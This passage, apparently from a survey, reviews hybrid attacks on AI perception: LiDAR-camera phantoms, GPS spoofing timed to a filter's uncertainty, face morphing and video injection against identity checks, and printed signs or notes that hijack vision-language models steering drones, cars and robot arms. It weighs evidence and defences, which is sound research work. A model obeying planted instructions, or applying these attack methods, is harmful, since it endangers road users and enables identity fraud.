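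The early-fusion system they describe projects every LiDAR point onto a pixel in the camera image and attaches that pixel's visual features to the point. The attacker chooses a position on the road for the phantom and places the false points there. He then uses the calibration *T* and the projection formula to find the pixels that show that position, and aims the pattern at those pixels. Each false point in the pedestrian's shape then picks up the visual features of a pedestrian, unless the alignment is wrong and the point picks up the features of the road beside the pattern.

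The alignment has to be precise because a distant pedestrian is small in the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide is 17.5 pixels wide at 20 metres and less than 9 at 40 metres. The attacker has no direct access to the calibration and has to estimate it, and a small error can move the picture off the points.

Any delay between the two false signals adds to the error. A LiDAR of the kind used in the experiment completes a rotation every 100 milliseconds, and the fusion software combines camera and LiDAR data recorded within tens of milliseconds of each other. If the false signals are 50 milliseconds apart while the car turns at 10 degrees a second, the car turns half a degree between them, which shifts the camera image by about 6 pixels. That is a third of the pedestrian's width at 20 metres and over two-thirds at 40. The attacker therefore has to keep correcting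 both signals as the car moves.

Khan and Hasan edited recorded sensor data in software and did not build this equipment or run a physical attack. The recordings came from KITTI, a public collection of matching camera and LiDAR data from real roads. They pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each image and added a matching group of points to the LiDAR file, 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object at the intended place with confidence above 0.5.

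| Measure | Vehicle phantoms | Pedestrian phantoms | All phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 176 of 200 (88.0%) | 166 of 200 (83.0%) | 342 of 400 (85.5%) |
| Mean confidence when detected | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Median confidence when detected | 0.79 | 0.56 | not given |

The detector gave the vehicle phantoms high scores, but many of the pedestrian phantoms barely passed the threshold. Half of the successful pedestrian phantoms scored between 0.5 and 0.56, so raising the threshold to 0.56 would have cut their success rate from 83% to about 41%. Khan and Hasan call the scores alarmingly high, which fits the vehicles much better than the pedestrians.

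The choice of detector is a more serious problem. Khan and Hasan used PointPillars, which they describe as part of an early-fusion pipeline, but PointPillars as first published takes only point clouds as input. Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a LiDAR-only detector, and so does the background chapter of the survey by Khan and colleagues, which Khan and Hasan co-wrote. Khan and Hasan say they projected the points into the image and used a pre-trained model, but they do not explain how that model used the visual features.

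They also report no control that adds the LiDAR points but leaves the picture unchanged. If such a control had also succeeded about 85% of the time, the false picture would have contributed nothing. Nor do they report a control with only the false picture, or a test with the picture and points in different places. Since the added points imitated real cars and pedestrians, the result may mostly show that a LiDAR detector recognises realistic points. It remains plausible that agreement between two false signals defeats fusion, but this result isn't good evidence for it.

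Producing the signals physically could be much harder than editing the files. Khan and colleagues, who had tried an earlier version on a single scene, list several obstacles. Filters in vehicle cameras block much infrared light, sunlight and distance weaken the pattern, and a beam that is too bright saturates the image sensor. The LiDAR pulses must also arrive at the right moment to produce points at the chosen distance. Software-only tests are common in this field, and only 15 of the 48 studies in the survey include real-world tests.

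### Deception that builds up over time

A false object in one frame may not affect driving, because tracking software checks each new position against the object's earlier movement. A common method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next position and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *K* · (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²)

Here *s* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *r* is the uncertainty of the measurement, both in metres. The less certain the prediction, the more weight *K* the filter gives to the measurement. Many systems also reject a measurement if

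(measurement − prediction)²/(*s*² + *r*²) > *τ*

If *τ* is set so that 99% of normal measurements of one coordinate pass, the filter accepts differences up to about 2.6 times the combined uncertainty √(*s*² + *r*²).

Hallyburton and colleagues included a 99% check of this kind when they tested the frustum attack on a tracker. In a simulated junction, they added ten groups of 65 false points over two seconds, shifting each group so that a false car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The detector and the tracker accepted eight of the ten groups. The tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second, which could trigger sudden evasive action. In a simulated motorway scene, five false groups in one second made the car ahead seem to pull away, so adaptive cruise control would speed up towards the real car.

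They also added false points to recordings from a simulator and ran the Apollo software on them. Apollo detected a nearby object and braked hard. The researchers edited recordings and replayed the resulting commands afterwards, so Apollo's decisions did not change what the sensors recorded next, as they would in a full closed-loop test.

The same kind of filter can estimate the car's own position by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and, in some vehicles, LiDAR scans matched to a map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, attacked this estimate using only false satellite signals. In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits until the filter gives too much weight to satellite positioning, then exploits the error.

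An example with invented numbers shows why waiting helps. Suppose satellite readings have an uncertainty of 0.2 metres and the attacker shifts the readings sideways by 1 metre. If the filter's prediction has an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, the combined uncertainty is about 0.22 metres. The filter accepts differences of up to 0.58 metres, so it rejects the false reading.

Later the LiDAR matches the map poorly for a while, and the prediction's uncertainty grows to 0.6 metres. The filter now accepts differences of up to 1.63 metres, and *K* rises to 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. The same false reading passes the check and moves the estimate by 0.9 metres.

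After this correction, the filter's uncertainty falls to about 0.19 metres, because it treats the false reading as useful information. A correct LiDAR position with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres now differs from the estimate by 0.9 metres, but the filter accepts a difference of only 0.55 metres. It therefore rejects the LiDAR position, and the attacker can push the estimate further with the next false signal. The car steers to correct a deviation that does not exist and leaves its lane.

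An attacker cannot read the filter's uncertainty but can send a small false offset and watch how far the car drifts. Each false reading the filter accepts makes it more likely to accept the next, so the attack is multi-stage, though not hybrid. The attack also shows that attackers don't always need to coordinate attacks on several sensors, because a well-timed attack on one sensor can make the filter discard data from another.

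### What consistency checks detect

A geometric check compares where the sensors place an object. It detects false points in front of an empty stretch of road, or a false picture with no solid object behind it. False points inside a real car's frustum pass because a single camera cannot measure their distance, and an aligned pair of false signals would also pass. A pair of cameras can measure distance, and a defence called LIFE uses such a pair to compare camera and LiDAR data. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, but argue that it would miss the frustum attack because it compares distances at only a few points. LIFE's developers acknowledge that it cannot detect false objects very close to or behind real ones.

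Checks that compare measurements over time detect objects that flicker, jump or move impossibly fast. They force the attacker to sustain the deception for longer and to move the false object smoothly, which is hard with a laser from the roadside. But a false object that moves smoothly still passes, and FusionRipper can make the check reject correct measurements.

Physical checks rely on solid objects blocking laser light. CARLO, a defence for LiDAR detectors, discards an object if too many laser points seem to have passed through it. ShadowCatcher looks for the empty region that should appear behind a real object. In principle, a false car in the open fails both tests because injected points block nothing, but a false car behind a real one can pass because the real car has already blocked most of the laser light there.

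Hallyburton and colleagues tested three defences, CARLO, ShadowCatcher and SVF, using nearly 25,000 simulated frustum attacks for each. SVF gives the LiDAR detector an extra score for each point based on the front view.

| Defence | Detectors | Frustum attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Four with fusion | 99.8–100% |
| CARLO | Three with LiDAR alone | 92.3–100% |
| SVF | One with LiDAR alone | 90.3% |
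| ShadowCatcher | Four with fusion | 57.8–90.5% |

ShadowCatcher did best, but it also discarded 64–97% of the real objects, which makes it useless in a car. Its developers had reported much better results, but Hallyburton and colleagues say the developers tuned it on the test data and gave it the true position of every object. A real car has only its detector's estimates of those positions, and small errors in a bounding box change the expected shadow.

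The researchers rebuilt all three defences because no source code was available, so some of the weakness could come from their versions. But the rebuilt CARLO and SVF greatly reduced the success of ordinary false points near the car, as their developers had found. All the attacks in the table placed the points behind the real car, where physical checks are weakest, so the results provide little evidence about false points in front of it.

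Distance weakens CARLO as well. LiDAR beams spread out, so fewer of them pass through a distant object. With 200 false points 30 metres away, CARLO distinguished false cars from real ones little better than guessing. Khan and Hasan placed their phantoms 20 to 40 metres ahead and tested no defence. A physical check should detect these phantoms because the original laser points behind them were left in place, but CARLO might still miss them at that range.

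CARLO also gives the attacker a new way to hide a real car. If the attacker adds random points behind the car, laser light seems to have passed through it, so CARLO discards the car as false. With 200 points, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away. A defence that deletes suspicious objects can therefore be more dangerous than one that slows the self-driving car and waits for more evidence.

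False points that line up with a real car from the victim's position will usually not line up with it from another vehicle in the next lane. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistency check for vehicles that share sensor data. Each vehicle combines its own data with that of a few neighbours, measures how much the result differs from what it detects alone, and excludes neighbours who cause large differences. This is a suitable defence against an attacker who sends false data from a compromised neighbour. But the check uses the vehicle's own detections as the reference, so if a frustum attack has deceived its LiDAR, the vehicle may exclude the neighbours whose data are correct.

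## Forged faces at identity checks

A bank that opens accounts by phone must verify that the person holding the phone is the person named on an identity document. Like the sensor fusion in the previous section, this check relies on agreement between two sources, the photograph in the document and the face in front of the camera. An attacker can tamper with either or both.

### The stages of a face check

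The applicant first photographs a passport or driving licence. The software checks the document for signs of forgery and extracts the portrait. The phone's camera then records the applicant's face, and a liveness test checks the recording for signs of a living person, such as natural skin texture or nodding when instructed. The software then compares the recorded face with the portrait.

Kunwar and Rattani (2025), in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection*, break face recognition into three steps. The software finds the face in each picture, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and the software measures how close the two vectors are. With cosine similarity, a common measure, two faces match if

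cos(*g*(*a*), *g*(*b*)) > *τ*

Here *a* and *b* are the pictures, *g* is the network and *τ* is the threshold. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine applicants.

In a presentation attack, the camera works normally and records a physical fake. In video injection, the attacker replaces the camera's feed with a video, so no fake needs to be in front of the lens. This changes which traces a detector can find. A photograph of a screen often contains moiré, an interference pattern between the screen's pixels and the camera's, while an injected video contains no trace of a print or screen. If the video is a deepfake, in which software has swapped or animated a face, it may show signs of editing. But an attacker could also inject an unaltered recording of the victim, and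 then the only thing wrong with the video is that it did not come from the camera.

An unpredictable instruction, such as a request to nod, helps against a video prepared in advance. It helps much less against software that puts the victim's face on the attacker's head in real time, because the attacker can follow the instruction.

| Attack | Document | Face the software receives | What the attack has to get past |
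|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or mask | The victim's | Physical fake of the victim | Liveness test |
| Video injection | The victim's | Video of the victim | Liveness test and any check of the video's source |
| Forged document | Forged, with the attacker's portrait | The attacker's real face | Document check |
| Morphing | Genuine, with a blended portrait | The attacker's real face | Portrait check when the document is issued, then matching |

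### A blended face in a genuine passport

Face morphing is the clearest hybrid attack on identity checks. A morph is a digital blend of two faces that resembles both people. In some countries, passport applicants supply their own photographs, so an accomplice can apply with a morph of himself and the attacker. If the official accepts it, the authority issues a genuine passport in the accomplice's name, which the attacker later presents at a border. The only check that fails there is face matching, which wrongly accepts the attacker as the passport's owner. The document check and the liveness test both give correct results, because the passport is genuine and a live person is in front of the camera.

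Kunwar and Rattani list morphing among digital attacks, but that category covers only the altered picture, not the person who later uses it. The attack is multi-stage and hybrid because the digitally altered picture first goes into the document and the attacker then appears at the border in person.

A little geometry shows why one picture can match two people. Suppose the feature vectors of both faces have length 1 and a cosine similarity of *s*. A vector of length 1 exactly halfway between them has a similarity to each of

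√((1 + *s*)/2)

If the two people's similarity *s* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, they don't match each other, but the halfway vector matches both with a similarity of 0.77. The attacker's face at the border will differ somewhat from the photograph used in the blend. If the similarity between that face and the photograph is 0.8, and the difference is unrelated to the accomplice's face, the attacker's similarity to the morph falls to about 0.62, which is still a match.

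These numbers are invented, and a real network may not place a blended picture exactly halfway. But they show the drawback of raising the threshold. A threshold above 0.62 would stop this morph, but it could also reject more honest travellers whose passport photographs are old.

The issuing authority can remove the first stage by taking the photograph itself. Otherwise it can search the submitted picture for traces of blending, or a border guard's software can compare the portrait with a fresh photograph of the traveller. Judging such a detector requires both the share of morphs it misses and the share of genuine photographs it flags, measured at the same threshold. If a detector misses 20% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs, then among 100,000 applications with 10 morphs it would find 8 morphs and flag about 1,000 honest applicants. Officials would have to examine about 125 innocent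 people for every morph they found.

### Documented cases

Some attacks on face checks need no machine learning. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes a presentation attack outside the laboratory, in which local government staff in Wenzhou used printed masks of colleagues' faces to clock in for them. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be unreliable.

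*ATLAS* (2020), a database of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, records a fraud against California's unemployment benefits. A man collected stolen names, birth dates and social security numbers and obtained fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. He uploaded the licences with a selfie to ID.me, a company that verifies identities for the state. Its software correctly matched the selfie to the licence photograph, since both showed the same man, and some of the claims went ahead. As with morphing, the attacker had corrupted the reference portrait so that he could use his own face, but here the document was a forgery that a better document check might have caught.

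The best-known case of video injection is a tax fraud in Shanghai. According to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, two people bought biometric data and turned high-resolution pictures into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, describes how they then fed the videos to the face recognition service in place of a camera image, entered the tax system under their victims' identities, and sent invoices to supposed clients. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they began in 2018, used a shell company and collected 77 million dollars.

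The Shanghai authorities announced that they had prosecuted the two, which is good evidence that the fraud took place. The amount is less certain. Biometric Update reports an alleged 500 million yuan (76.2 million dollars), citing the *South China Morning Post*, which was reporting on an article in a Chinese newspaper. Agreement between the databases adds little if they rely on the same press reports. The sum could also be the total value of the false invoices, which may be far more than the pair kept. The attack success rate can't be estimated from a successful fraud, because failed attempts produce no invoices.

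The second injection case in ATLAS is a 2025 demonstration by the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. A red team attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* reproduces the record. KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity check that banks carry out on new clients. The red team replaced a phone's camera feed with a deepfake and passed the face check under the victim's identity. The record lists financial harm as the final step, but only as something the researchers could have caused.

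Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that iProov presents the scenario's inclusion in ATLAS as recognition that the risk now goes beyond presentation attacks. iProov's demonstration shows that the method can work, but the company has a commercial interest in the threat, and the ATLAS entry is not an independent replication. The Shanghai case is better evidence that criminals use video injection, though the iProov test better shows how a newer version works. Both attacks are digital rather than hybrid, because neither needed a fake in front of a camera.

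ATLAS also contains a physical attack on a commercial face identification service. A red team with a valid account queried the service to learn whom it could identify. The team then trained a substitute model on public data, used expectation over transformation to compute a pattern, and placed a printed copy in the scene. The service returned the wrong identities the team had chosen. Because the queries did not alter the service, this was a physical attack with digital reconnaissance. The recorded steps include no success rate, but they show that the method explained earlier can work on a commercial product whose model the attackers could not inspect.

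### From separate detectors to joint ones

Researchers long treated physical fakes and digital forgeries as separate problems. Detectors of physical fakes relied on the flatness of paper or the moiré patterns of a screen, while deepfake detectors relied on inconsistent noise, texture or blending. A company that wanted protection from both had to run two models.

In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb and Liu (2021) found that leading defences were nearly perfect within one category of attack but did poorly across several. They assembled 448,000 attack images of 25 types, along with 341,000 genuine ones. Their detector automatically groups similar attack types, learns shared features within each group, and treats unrelated groups separately. It caught 94.73% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.2% of genuine faces.

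Early joint datasets merged existing collections of different people. If the deepfakes show one group of people and the printed photographs another, a model can score well by recognising people or backgrounds. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, addressed this with UniAttackData, in which each of 1,800 people appears in a genuine video and in both physical and digital attacks. The dataset has two physical attack types, prints and screen replays, and twelve digital ones. Six of the digital types edit the face, for example by swapping or animating it, and the other six add adversarial changes.

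Fang and colleagues give a total of 29,706 videos, but the *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024), a competition based on the dataset, gives 28,706. The totals differ because Fang and colleagues list 6,400 physical attacks and the challenge paper lists 5,400. The lower figure better fits the dataset's description, since two print recordings and one replay for each of 1,800 people make 5,400.

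The dataset comes with two tests. In the first, training and test images both contain all kinds of attack. The second is called "leave-one-type-out", but it leaves out a whole family of attacks, physical or digital. In one half of this test, the detector trains on genuine faces and digital attacks, then is tested on genuine faces and 5,400 physical attacks. In the other half, it trains on physical attacks and is tested on 21,506 digital ones.

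### How a joint detector works

SUEDE (Xie, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. SUEDE adds several small networks, called experts, to the layers, or blocks, of CLIP that process the picture.

The software first cuts the face picture into small squares and turns each into a vector *x*. In every block, a shared expert processes all the vectors. A gating network also scores four specialised experts and selects two of them for each vector. The block then adds up the results:

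*y* = *SE*(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

*SE* is the shared expert, *E*ᵢ is a selected expert, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. For a square with a moiré pattern, the gate might give one expert a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. Training determines what each expert responds to.

After the last block, the software has one vector for the whole picture. A second part of CLIP has turned written descriptions of real and fake faces into vectors of the same kind. SUEDE chooses the description whose vector is closest to the picture's.

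Training minimises

*L* = *L*(label) + 0.001 · *L*(gate) + 0.01 · *L*(balance)

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises large raw scores in the gating network, and the third stops one expert from handling most of the inputs.

The shared expert matters because the two families are only partly alike. When Xie and colleagues added only specialised experts to an ordinary vision model, detection hardly improved. They argue that such experts redundantly learn what all the pictures have in common, such as the structure of a face. The shared expert starts with CLIP's parameters, which already encode useful information about images, so the other experts can learn the differences.

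Face matching needs features that stay the same when lighting and texture change, while attack detection needs features that capture those fine details. Kunwar and Rattani therefore designed a single model that takes the features for attack detection from its middle layers and those for matching from its last. They also trained the detector on genuine faces with artificially added moiré, colour shifts and blending errors.

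### Known attacks and new ones

The usual score for these detectors is the average classification error rate:

error = ½ · (share of attacks accepted + share of genuine faces rejected)

Guessing at random gives 50%. The next table compares results on the two UniAttackData tests. It includes the detector from *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also adds experts to CLIP and is trained to keep genuine and fake faces in compact, separate groups.

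| Detector | Error with both families in training | Error with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|
| FFD, designed for digital forgeries | 2.01% | 44.20% |
| Auxiliary, designed for physical fakes | 1.13% | 42.98% |
| CLIP, as tested by Xie and colleagues | 1.17% | 18.20% |
| Fang and colleagues | 0.52% | 22.42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.37% | 15.13% |
| SUEDE | 0.36% | 11.99% |

Even the older detectors do well when trained on both families, so the first column hardly shows a need for special joint designs. The need does show in the second column, where SUEDE's error on an unfamiliar family is about a quarter of that of the older specialised detectors, though still 33 times its error on familiar attacks.

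Much of the improvement comes from the base model. On the second test, an ordinary vision model of similar design had an error of 33.69%. CLIP reduced this to 18.20%, and adding the experts reduced it to 11.99%. Fang and colleagues reported 28.90% for their own CLIP baseline, so a difference of a few percentage points between methods from different groups means little.

Each figure in the last column is the average of only two tests, one for each missing family. Xie and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7.79 points, which implies an error of 17.5% to 19.8% on the harder test, depending on the formula they used. For the detector by Chen and colleagues, the same calculation gives 23.7% to 27.2%. An attacker who can choose the family will choose the harder one, so the error on the harder test matters more for security than the average.

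The choice of threshold explains part of the difference between methods. Besides the error rate, the papers report how often a detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random genuine face, which does not depend on any threshold. On the second test, Fang and colleagues' detector reached 91.97% on this measure and SUEDE reached 91.49%, but Fang and colleagues' detector made the correct decision only 67.35% of the time, compared with 88.99% for SUEDE. Fang and colleagues set the threshold on development images that contained only the familiar family. Their detector still ranked most unfamiliar attacks as more suspicious than genuine faces, but that threshold no longer separated the two well. SUEDE's advantage therefore seems to come less from recognising new attacks than from giving scores for which an old threshold still works.

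### Larger datasets and written explanations

UniAttackData contains no realistic masks and none of the most advanced generated faces. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends it into the larger UniAttackData+, which covers 2,875 people, 14 types of physical attack and 40 types of digital attack in 697,347 videos.

*Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 28.09% on a subset with 5,383 test samples, the lowest of the six methods compared. An earlier method had a higher error, 29.60%, but made more correct decisions overall (71.46% against 67.97%). Two of the other methods had errors of about 70%, far worse than guessing, which suggests a problem in how they were trained or evaluated. The comparison is therefore weak evidence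 for the new method. Still, error rose from below 1% on the older dataset to 28% on this subset, so low error on the older dataset doesn't mean the problem is solved in practice.

A result from July 2026 is more encouraging. In *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 830,000 images made with 10 methods and tested it on images of other people made with 30, at least 20 of which were new to it. The researchers used a language model to describe the visible flaws in each fake, such as a mismatch in skin tone between face and neck, and trained the detector to associate image regions with phrases from these descriptions. The error was 12.30%, compared with 15.24% when the descriptions were less specific and 15.88% for a similar model trained without text. Once trained, the detector needs only the image. Its 12.30%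 is not comparable with SUEDE's 11.99%, because this test leaves out individual methods rather than a whole family.

Other researchers want the detector itself to give reasons. *MS-MFAD* (2026) names the lack of explanations as one of two main weaknesses of joint detectors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniShield*, trained a language model that accepts images to name the type of attack and the evidence for it. They drew up a graph that links each type to typical clues, then rewarded the model during training according to

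reward for reasons = share of supporting clues named − *η* · share of conflicting clues named

where *η* sets the penalty for a clue that does not fit. This discourages contradictory explanations. But the reward compares the text with the graph, not with the picture. A model that correctly guesses "screen replay" can earn it by listing the usual signs of a screen, whether or not they are visible. A bank employee who reviews a rejected application should therefore not take such an explanation as proof.

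### Detecting an attack that combines both families

Xie and colleagues write that real attacks often combine physical and digital methods, but every fake in UniAttackData is either physical or digital. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on the dataset without being tested on a combined attack, such as a deepfake played on a screen in front of a camera.

Filming a deepfake as it plays on a screen may blur the editing errors that reveal it, just as printing and photographing an adversarial pattern can destroy it, but filming may also add moiré that reveals the attack. A detector that catches 99% of deepfake files and 99% of screen replays of genuine videos could therefore do better or worse than 99% on replayed deepfakes, and only a direct test can show which. A suitable test would use the same people in four conditions: a genuine face, a replay of a genuine video, a deepfake file,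 and a replay of that deepfake.

A joint detector misses morphing at the border because the camera records the attacker's real face, which the detector correctly reports as a live person. To catch the attack, the software also has to examine the passport portrait and compare it with the traveller. The detector misses the physical backdoor triggers described earlier for the same reason, since a man wearing real sunglasses is also a live person.

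Video injection needs its own test for a similar reason. Holding masks and screens in front of a phone doesn't show whether someone can replace the phone's camera feed. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection separately, and ISO, the international standards body, has also taken up the subject. An injection test has to check how the video reaches the system as well as what it shows, for example by sending an unaltered video of the right person through a replaced feed. A secure identity check should reject that video, even though a detector that looks only for forged faces should accept it.

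## Written instructions that hijack robots and vehicles

A robot that can read must determine the source of the text it sees, just as an identity check must determine the source of a video. In prompt injection through the physical scene, an attacker puts up a sign or note, and the model controlling the robot wrongly treats it as an instruction.

### How a picture becomes a plan

Some robots and experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. As Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", the model computes

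*F*(*q*, *x*) = *L*(*T*(*q*), *E*(*x*))

Here *q* is the written task and *x* is the camera image. The encoder *E* turns the image into lists of numbers, and *T* does the same for the task. The language model *L* uses both to write an answer, such as "brake" or "land on the left roof", which ordinary control software carries out.

Training an encoder on captioned pictures teaches it to link an object's appearance with its name, and also to link the written name with the object. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP, a model trained this way, named the object after the label. A planning model can make a worse mistake, because its output is a command to a robot or vehicle. It can't ignore written words, since road signs and warning labels carry instructions, but the image doesn't show who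 put up a sign or whether they had the authority to.

Unlike an adversarial patch, a sign works through the meaning of its words, so the attacker needs neither imperceptible noise nor the model's gradients. Large letters should also survive printing better than fine pixel patterns. For comparison, Burbano and colleagues tested an ordinary patch, computed with full access to a vision-language model that chose a roof for a drone to land on. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%. Their main tests of signs used other models, so these figures don't show how much better a sign works.

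### How CHAI searches for a sign

Holding up an order often fails. In one example, a driving model ignored a one-word sign but obeyed the same word in different colours. CHAI therefore searches over wording and appearance together:

maximise Σ [*F*(*q*, *R*(*x*ᵢ, *w*, *c*)) = *t*ᵢ] over *w* and *c*

*R* draws a sign with wording *w* and colours *c* into the image *x*ᵢ. The square brackets equal 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer *t*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. Summing over many images favours a sign that works from different viewpoints, much as expectation over transformation does for patches. The attacker needs only black-box access to the model, but must know the task and the operator's standing instructions.

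In the first step, a second language model proposes short phrases based on a description of the task, the standing instructions and the attacker's goal. Software draws each phrase into the images in high-contrast colours and counts how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants. The second model receives this score before it proposes the next phrase, so it can improve on phrases that failed.

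The next step chooses the phrase and the colours together with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples signs and shifts the odds towards the ones that worked. Suppose each of ten phrases starts with a 10% chance of selection. The software tests 100 random signs and keeps the best 20. If 12 of these use the same phrase, the simplest version of the method raises that phrase's chance to 60% for the next round. Burbano and colleagues also describe searching over font, size and position, but to save queries they varied only the colours and the wording in their experiments, with at most ten phrases.

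### Landing, driving and tracking

The researchers tested CHAI on three tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. In the landing task, a drone has to land on an empty roof rather than a crowded one. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM uses images from six cameras to choose an action, such as braking for pedestrians. In the tracking task, a drone looks for a police car. A detector finds the cars, and the vision-language model decides which one fits the description.

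The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the researchers added signs to image files.

| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, new images | Sign, images used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
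| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

The highest rate, 92.5%, comes from the tracking task with InternVL, on the same images that the search had used. On new images the rate fell to 66.5%. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking and its conclusion gives "up to 93%", but the results table supports only the conclusion's figure. Tracking is also the task that least resembles a hijacked command, because the attacker writes the name of a police force on an ordinary car, which is a false label rather than an order. On the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases even when no sign was present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

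The sign's wording mattered more than its colours. On the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poor wording and optimised colours succeeded in 6.3% of cases, while signs with well-chosen wording and plain colours succeeded in 25.5%. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. When the researchers optimised a separate sign for each image, success rose to 84.4% on the image each sign was made for but fell to 48.4% on new ones, so an attacker who can't predict the camera's view does better with a general sign.

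Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a closed-loop test in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When a sign labeled the debris-covered roof as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. Every run used the same flight path, so the test provides little evidence about other paths.

The physical test used printed signs, photographed with the camera of a small robot car. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its explanation but still recommended driving on because of the sign.

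These are rates of wrong commands in response to photographs, not of collisions. For the comparison, the researchers removed the sign and its support instead of putting up a harmless sign, so some of the effect on InternVL could come from the added object. For GPT-4o, the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

### Notes beside a robot arm

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (August 2026) used an overhead camera to photograph a table beside a real robot arm. The table held plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and the correct plan was to put a fruit in the blue basket. For each trial, they placed one of 20 printed notes or a harmless control note on the table and asked a model for a plan. They tested every note on three models, with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the operator's command, and repeated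 each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

The ranges below cover the three commands.

| Note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label, such as a sign marking a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| False message from an operator, system or safety authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
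| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages are much lower than CHAI's, partly because they include five labels that never worked and because the researchers did not optimise the notes. Even without optimisation, a false message from an authority often succeeded. Making a command more detailed did not help. Notes with a new sorting rule succeeded only when the operator had stated the old rule, which the new one could then replace.

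In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. But the answer format put the chosen item and basket before the explanation, so the explanation may be a justification of a choice already made.

They also attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and claim that it obeyed every note it mentioned, but their figures contradict this. Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, about 345 trials, while 90 attacks succeeded. It therefore complied in about 21% of the trials in which it mentioned the note, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. Qwen seems to have been both less likely to mention notes and better at rejecting them.

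The researchers never ran these corrupted plans on the arm, so the study cannot show how often a wrong plan leads to a wrong movement. The arm might fail to grasp the object, or a separate safety check might stop the movement.

Iranmanesh and Liu traced an error further through a robot's task, though only in simulation. Their household robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name on the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 of these runs and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

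The robot used CLIP to score how well each object matched the target's name. Real targets scored 0.28–0.30 and other objects 0.17–0.25, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.28. A sticker with the target's name scored about as high as the target, so no threshold could separate the two. The robot then stored the false label in a three-dimensional map. In several runs it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere, and later returned to pick it up without checking again.

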